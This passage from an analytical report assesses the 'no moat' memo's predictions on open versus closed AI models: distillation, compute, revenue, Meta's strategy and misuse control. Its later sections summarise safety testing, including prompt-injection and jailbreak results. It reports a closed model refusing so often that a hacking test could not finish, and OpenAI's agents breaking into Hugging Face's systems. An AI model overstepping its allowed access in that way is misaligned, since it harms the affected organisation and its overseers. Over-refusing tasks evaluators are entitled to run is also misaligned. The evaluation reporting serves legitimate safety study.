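| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model is small enough to meet Sernau's recommendation, and it kept most of R1's ability. These results look much better than the Berkeley experiment's, probably because both the data and the base models had improved. The 800,000 examples total about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 29 times the largest set of ChatGPT answers that Gudibande and colleagues used. DeepSeek's examples also showed how to reach an answer, and the company had discarded reasoning that led to wrong answers. The smallest models lost much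 more on AIME and graduate-level science (GPQA) than on the easier MATH test.

The best support for the memo on this point is how good small models had become by August 2025. Epoch AI found that anyone with a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA in July 2025, about the same as the 75% for OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 68.9% in April 2025, well above the 60% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored six months before.

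Small models also improved in Arena's ratings, which are based on human votes. The August 2023 version of Vicuna scored 1,145 against GPT-4's 1,275, so voters would be expected to prefer GPT-4 about two times in three. Two years later, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1,382, slightly more than the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Scores can also differ between sources. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scores 48% on GPQA in the hardware data, eleven points lower than in the table above.

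Small models let people at home use abilities that were at the frontier a year or less earlier. Sernau was therefore right about how cheaply people can run good models, but not about how developers reach the frontier. Several of the small models in Epoch's data are distilled versions of R1, which had to be built first.

### How quickly do methods spread?

Sernau's "no secret sauce" claim fits the history of reasoning models well. R1 appeared about four months after o1-preview, and Epoch AI says several developers followed OpenAI within months, some with several times less computing power. It estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Epoch also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method in only about two weeks.

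Something similar had happened in biology, where Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far better than earlier programs. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

Sernau expected departing employees to carry knowledge to competitors, but it also spreads when researchers talk to one another and work backwards from public information. Researchers also put more effort into something once they know it is possible. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that "nothing stays secret forever", describing a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and copy it.

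The lack of secrets also helps closed developers, however. OpenAI and Google could use the methods DeepSeek published. Copying also takes time. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving its models. A lack of secrets can therefore keep open models close behind the frontier without helping them pass it.

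Investors initially feared that R1 had changed more than this, and share prices fell sharply in January 2025. Cloutier and colleagues note that AI investments soon recovered. They also write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That must be an exaggeration, but their point is that later models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were the first open models to do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

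### The dispute over distillation

Open models may have caught up partly by training on closed models' answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It alleges that MiniMax used at least 10 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens each, an assumption Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert, that would be 100 billion tokens, more than twenty times the amount DeepSeek used to distil R1.

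DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text written by OpenAI's models. But *DeepSeek-R1* says that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This explanation covers only pretraining, so it does not establish what any company did in later training stages or with later models.

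Outsiders have tried to trace such borrowing by looking for words and phrases that particular models overuse. One analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from using OpenAI's outputs to using those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this analysis, and also mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's.

Nobody has measured well how much distillation helps. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation alone may save less. The savings also vary greatly by subject. For the Qwen models trained on R1's answers, they were several-fold on GPQA and far larger on MATH.

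A developer that wants to overtake OpenAI can't rely on distillation alone, because a model trained on another model's answers can become only about as capable as that model, as Gudibande and colleagues pointed out in 2023. To go further, the developer has to run its own reinforcement learning. The closed companies can also withhold their best models or offer them only to selected customers, which leaves competitors nothing to copy.

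### Computing power as a moat

Computing power is harder to copy than a method. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. Epoch AI considers whether a developer with a tenth of the computing power could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods or distilling their models. It expects the richer companies to invent at least as much, since they can run more experiments and pay higher salaries, and thinks copying helps both sides. Distillation favours the poorer developers, but probably not enough to cancel a tenfold difference.

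Yet the same figures show that all that spending has bought only a small lead. Two separate evaluations put GLM-5.2, made by Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), about six months behind OpenAI. An advantage in computing power may keep a company ahead, but only by months and only while it keeps outspending everyone else.

That lead could grow. Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the lag had stayed fairly constant because the difference in computing power had not changed much. By then, American companies were building data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each, while US export controls restricted the chips Chinese companies could buy. Chinese developers could still rent computing power abroad or obtain smuggled chips, but Epoch thought the difference was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's co-founder and chief scientist, said the gap between American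 and Chinese AI might be widening. The leading companies could also extend their lead by running more copies of their best models to speed up their research.

The volunteers Sernau described also need a company that will pay for pretraining and then give the result away, and companies change their minds about that. After R1, Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models and released the weights of ERNIE 4.5. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. Meta, whose leaked weights had started the volunteers' work, argued publicly for open models in July 2024. By April 2026 it was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed at first and offer open versions "eventually".

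## Have closed companies lost paying customers and control over use?

Closed companies have not lost their paying customers. Their revenue is growing fast, although open models have taken over much of the cheap, routine work on at least one large marketplace. Meta, which Sernau called the clear winner, has fallen behind Chinese companies in making open models. Closed companies still control who can use some dangerous abilities, but only until open models have them too.

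### Revenue

Anthropic, which Sernau's memo did not mention, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarter-on-quarter growth slowed to about 47%, from 144% in the previous quarter. The company made an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit of $974 million. It mainly blamed the high price of computing power on short-term contracts and also cited $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, neither of which is related to customers leaving.

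OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, as Dina reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). By that measure, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Some of the money went into developing new models, so the loss does not mean OpenAI sells each answer for less than it costs to produce. The two companies' revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

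OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts", and Anthropic told investors that lower prices and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without those reductions, the same usage would have increased Anthropic's revenue by a little over 50% instead of 47%. Cheap open models may explain some of the price cuts, but Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with each other.

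Sernau was right that OpenAI's position was weak, but it lost its early lead among business customers mostly to other closed companies, not to the open models he expected. *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, in The National Law Review, reports an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that OpenAI's share of the business market fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. Menlo estimated Anthropic's share at 32% and Google's at 20%, with closed models handling 87% of businesses' AI work.

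### Share of tokens and share of money

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models from different companies and switch easily between them. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. By the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz's count, all open-weight models together handled 69.1% of the June tokens that he could assign to an open or a closed model.

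Open models' share of the money is much smaller. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices and usage on OpenRouter. From May to September 2025, closed models accounted for almost 80% of tokens and nearly 96% of revenue, according to MIT Sloan. Dividing each group's share of revenue by its share of tokens gives the relative price:

(96 ÷ 80) / (4 ÷ 20) = 6

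This agrees with Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who reports from the same research that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average.

By the summer of 2026, open models had most of the tokens on OpenRouter, but probably still not most of the spending. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had only about 12% of the site's tokens but roughly half of the spending, so customers paid about seven times as much per token for Claude as for everything else there. The other half of the spending went to open models, OpenAI, Google and the remaining closed companies.

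OpenRouter is also a poor guide to the whole market. Nagle and Yue estimated that it handled just under 1% of the business of running language models, and Nagle pointed out that its users are unusually willing to try open models. Some headlines leave this out. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* (Park, 2026) presents its headline figure as American business usage, but the figure is a weekly peak on OpenRouter.

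Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses, has data on a wider range of companies. In July 2026, 43.5% of US businesses in its data paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Among businesses that used AI, 6.1% paid for platforms that offer many models, including open ones, up from 4.5% in January.

Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* calls use of these platforms an "imperfect proxy" for use of open models. The 6.1% figure misses companies that run open weights on their own computers. It also counts companies rather than spending, and companies on the platforms tend to use AI heavily, so they may account for more than 6.1% of spending. But as of July, Ramp had seen no meaningful effect on spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nagle and Yue's 4% is still the best figure for open models' share of spending,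 although it covers only one marketplace in 2025.

Some well-known companies have nevertheless adopted open models. The Record reported in November 2026 (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*) that the Republican chairs of two congressional committees had named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese open models. The chairs consider this a security risk, but also say companies choose these models because they are cheap, good and easy to customize.

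### Where are open models good enough?

Sernau said people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was "comparable in quality". Whether a free model is comparable depends on the task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the best open model of June 2026 with closed models on sale at the time, with all scores given as percentages.

| Test | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
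|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (private) | Translating programs into other languages | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
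| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

All three models score so close to 100% in mathematics that the test can hardly distinguish them. GLM-5.2 needed a particular prompt from Z.ai to do so, and scored 5 to 10% lower without it. Still, a customer with problems of this difficulty would gain little by paying more for a closed model.

The difference is large in programming. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on CAISI's private test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high. Closed companies also earn much of their money from programming. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter and attributes this partly to coding agents.

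Much office work is easier than that. Axios says businesses can use cheaper models for summaries, data extraction, customer service and routine coding. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said such models can cost up to 50 times less than the best ones. One investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of businesses' requests. Even if that happened, closed companies could keep a large share of the revenue by charging much more for the other 5%.

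The discount is smaller for the best open models because they are large and expensive to run. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios, so Anthropic charged about 1.7 times as much, far below the average ratio of six that Nagle and Yue found in 2025.

Nagle and Yue's study is the strongest evidence against Sernau's claim, because it suggests that many customers paid for closed models when an open one would have done as well. They found only modest performance benefits from paying the higher prices, and MIT Sloan puts the potential savings at 70%. Benchmarks may have missed differences that mattered to those customers, but in 2025 comparable scores at a much lower price did not make most of them switch.

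### What else do customers pay for?

Customers also pay for the software around a model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning revenue at a rate of nearly $1 billion a year by October 2025, according to Artificial Intelligencer's *Inside Anthropic's ambitious 2026 revenue goal*. Its use gives Anthropic data for training later models. Someone who downloads an open model gets neither the tool nor that data.

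Closed companies also keep customers partly through habit. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Ramp expects OpenAI and Anthropic to defend themselves with their distribution, products and customers' trust. Sernau hardly discussed ordinary business advantages like these.

Security is one reason for such trust. An AI agent that reads a company's email may come across a message containing an attacker's hidden instructions. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to find new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted attack longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed ones.

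Open models are not free to use either. The models that impressed Sernau ran on a laptop, but the best ones in 2026 need expensive hardware, which most customers rent. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* points out that a Chinese model may run on an American company's servers and on Nvidia or AMD processors, with another company adapting it for the customer. The server company, the chipmaker and the company adapting the model can all earn money from it, even though its developer gave it away.

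Some customers will accept those costs in return for control. According to Fortune (2026), businesses can fine-tune open models more freely and be surer that nobody is using their data to train a competing product. Sernau also listed privacy and customization among the advantages of open models, and neither requires them to match the most capable models.

### Meta and the other open developers

Meta's position was strongest in 2023 and 2024. It published Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially, and Llama 3.1 405B came close to the best closed models. DeepSeek built some of its distilled versions of R1 on Llama 3 models, but Meta gained no special advantage from that work.

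Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Critics alleged that its training data contained answers to benchmark questions, according to *Life After Llama*. Two months later Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Meta also offered some new researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

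The first result was Muse Spark, a closed model that Meta announced on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta described it as part of "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts". Meta would hardly have needed to start again if outsiders' improvements to Llama had been as valuable to it as Sernau expected. The change also worried developers who had built projects on Llama.

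Meta stayed fully closed for only four months. On 10 August it released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the reversal to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses wanting control over their models.

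The larger model arrived on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. It can run at home on two top Apple desktops with a combined terabyte of memory if each weight takes up no more than about ten bits. Its licence limits commercial use, whereas Muse Glimmer came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

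The words "most capable US" in Meta's title matter because Chinese companies now lead open development. By Raschka's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in early December 2026. Sernau's claim about Meta was reasonable in spring 2023, when most of the volunteers were working on LLaMA, but did not remain so.

His advice to Google fared better. In February 2024 Google published the weights of its first Gemma models, which had about 2 and 7 billion parameters. Sernau had suggested giving away small models like these. OpenAI followed with gpt-oss in August 2025 and Amazon with Ergo in December 2026. Google and OpenAI kept their most capable models closed, so they could seek influence among open developers without giving up their main products. This is less than Sernau wanted, because he thought a company could not both drive innovation and control it.

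### Control over use

Open models give people with harmful aims an alternative to closed ones, as Sernau said they would. GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it, even when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But it refused none of ten practical tasks that involved building attacks on software flaws without an openly malicious request. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

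Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting to attack software or networks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an even greater contrast in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test. SaferAI probably found fewer refusals than CAISI because it set tasks instead of making openly malicious requests.

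All of these results understate what a determined person could do with an open model because, as CAISI points out, anyone who runs the weights on their own computers can remove the safeguards. Training an open model to refuse therefore gives its developer little lasting control.

Companies can also lose control over how people use closed models. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a closed company can fix its model for everyone at once, which an open developer can't do because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

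Whether this control is "a fiction" depends on what the free models can do. In July 2026, Kimi K3 did much worse than the best closed models in the two governments' hacking tests. The two strongest closed models completed the simulated attack on a company network in six and seven of ten attempts, while K3 completed it only once. Sernau's claim was therefore false for at least some dangerous abilities.

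The testers measured the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3 may therefore have been more useful to an attacker without special access, even though it was less capable. UK AISI and CAISI judged that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

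On one reading, restrictions on closed models only delay misuse. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6's hacking ability about four months after Opus 4.6 was released. After that, restricting Opus 4.6 could no longer keep that level of ability from attackers. If open models keep catching up, attackers will also be able to get the abilities that K3 lacked.

On the other reading, the restrictions are meant to provide those months. A software company can use a closed model to find and repair a flaw before attackers have a free model that can exploit it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that defenders need the time because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack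 can stop millions more, though Papadatos considers that overstated.

The second reading fits the evidence better for the most advanced hacking, where closed models were still clearly ahead. For less demanding misuse, the free models are already good enough, and Sernau was right. How much the delay helps depends on whether defenders use it, and four months is short for organisations that are slow to update their software.

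Developers of open models can extend that time by acting before release. Moonshot voluntarily removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai voluntarily delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviewing some closed frontier models for hacking risks, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet seem to cover open models, which nobody can withdraw after release.
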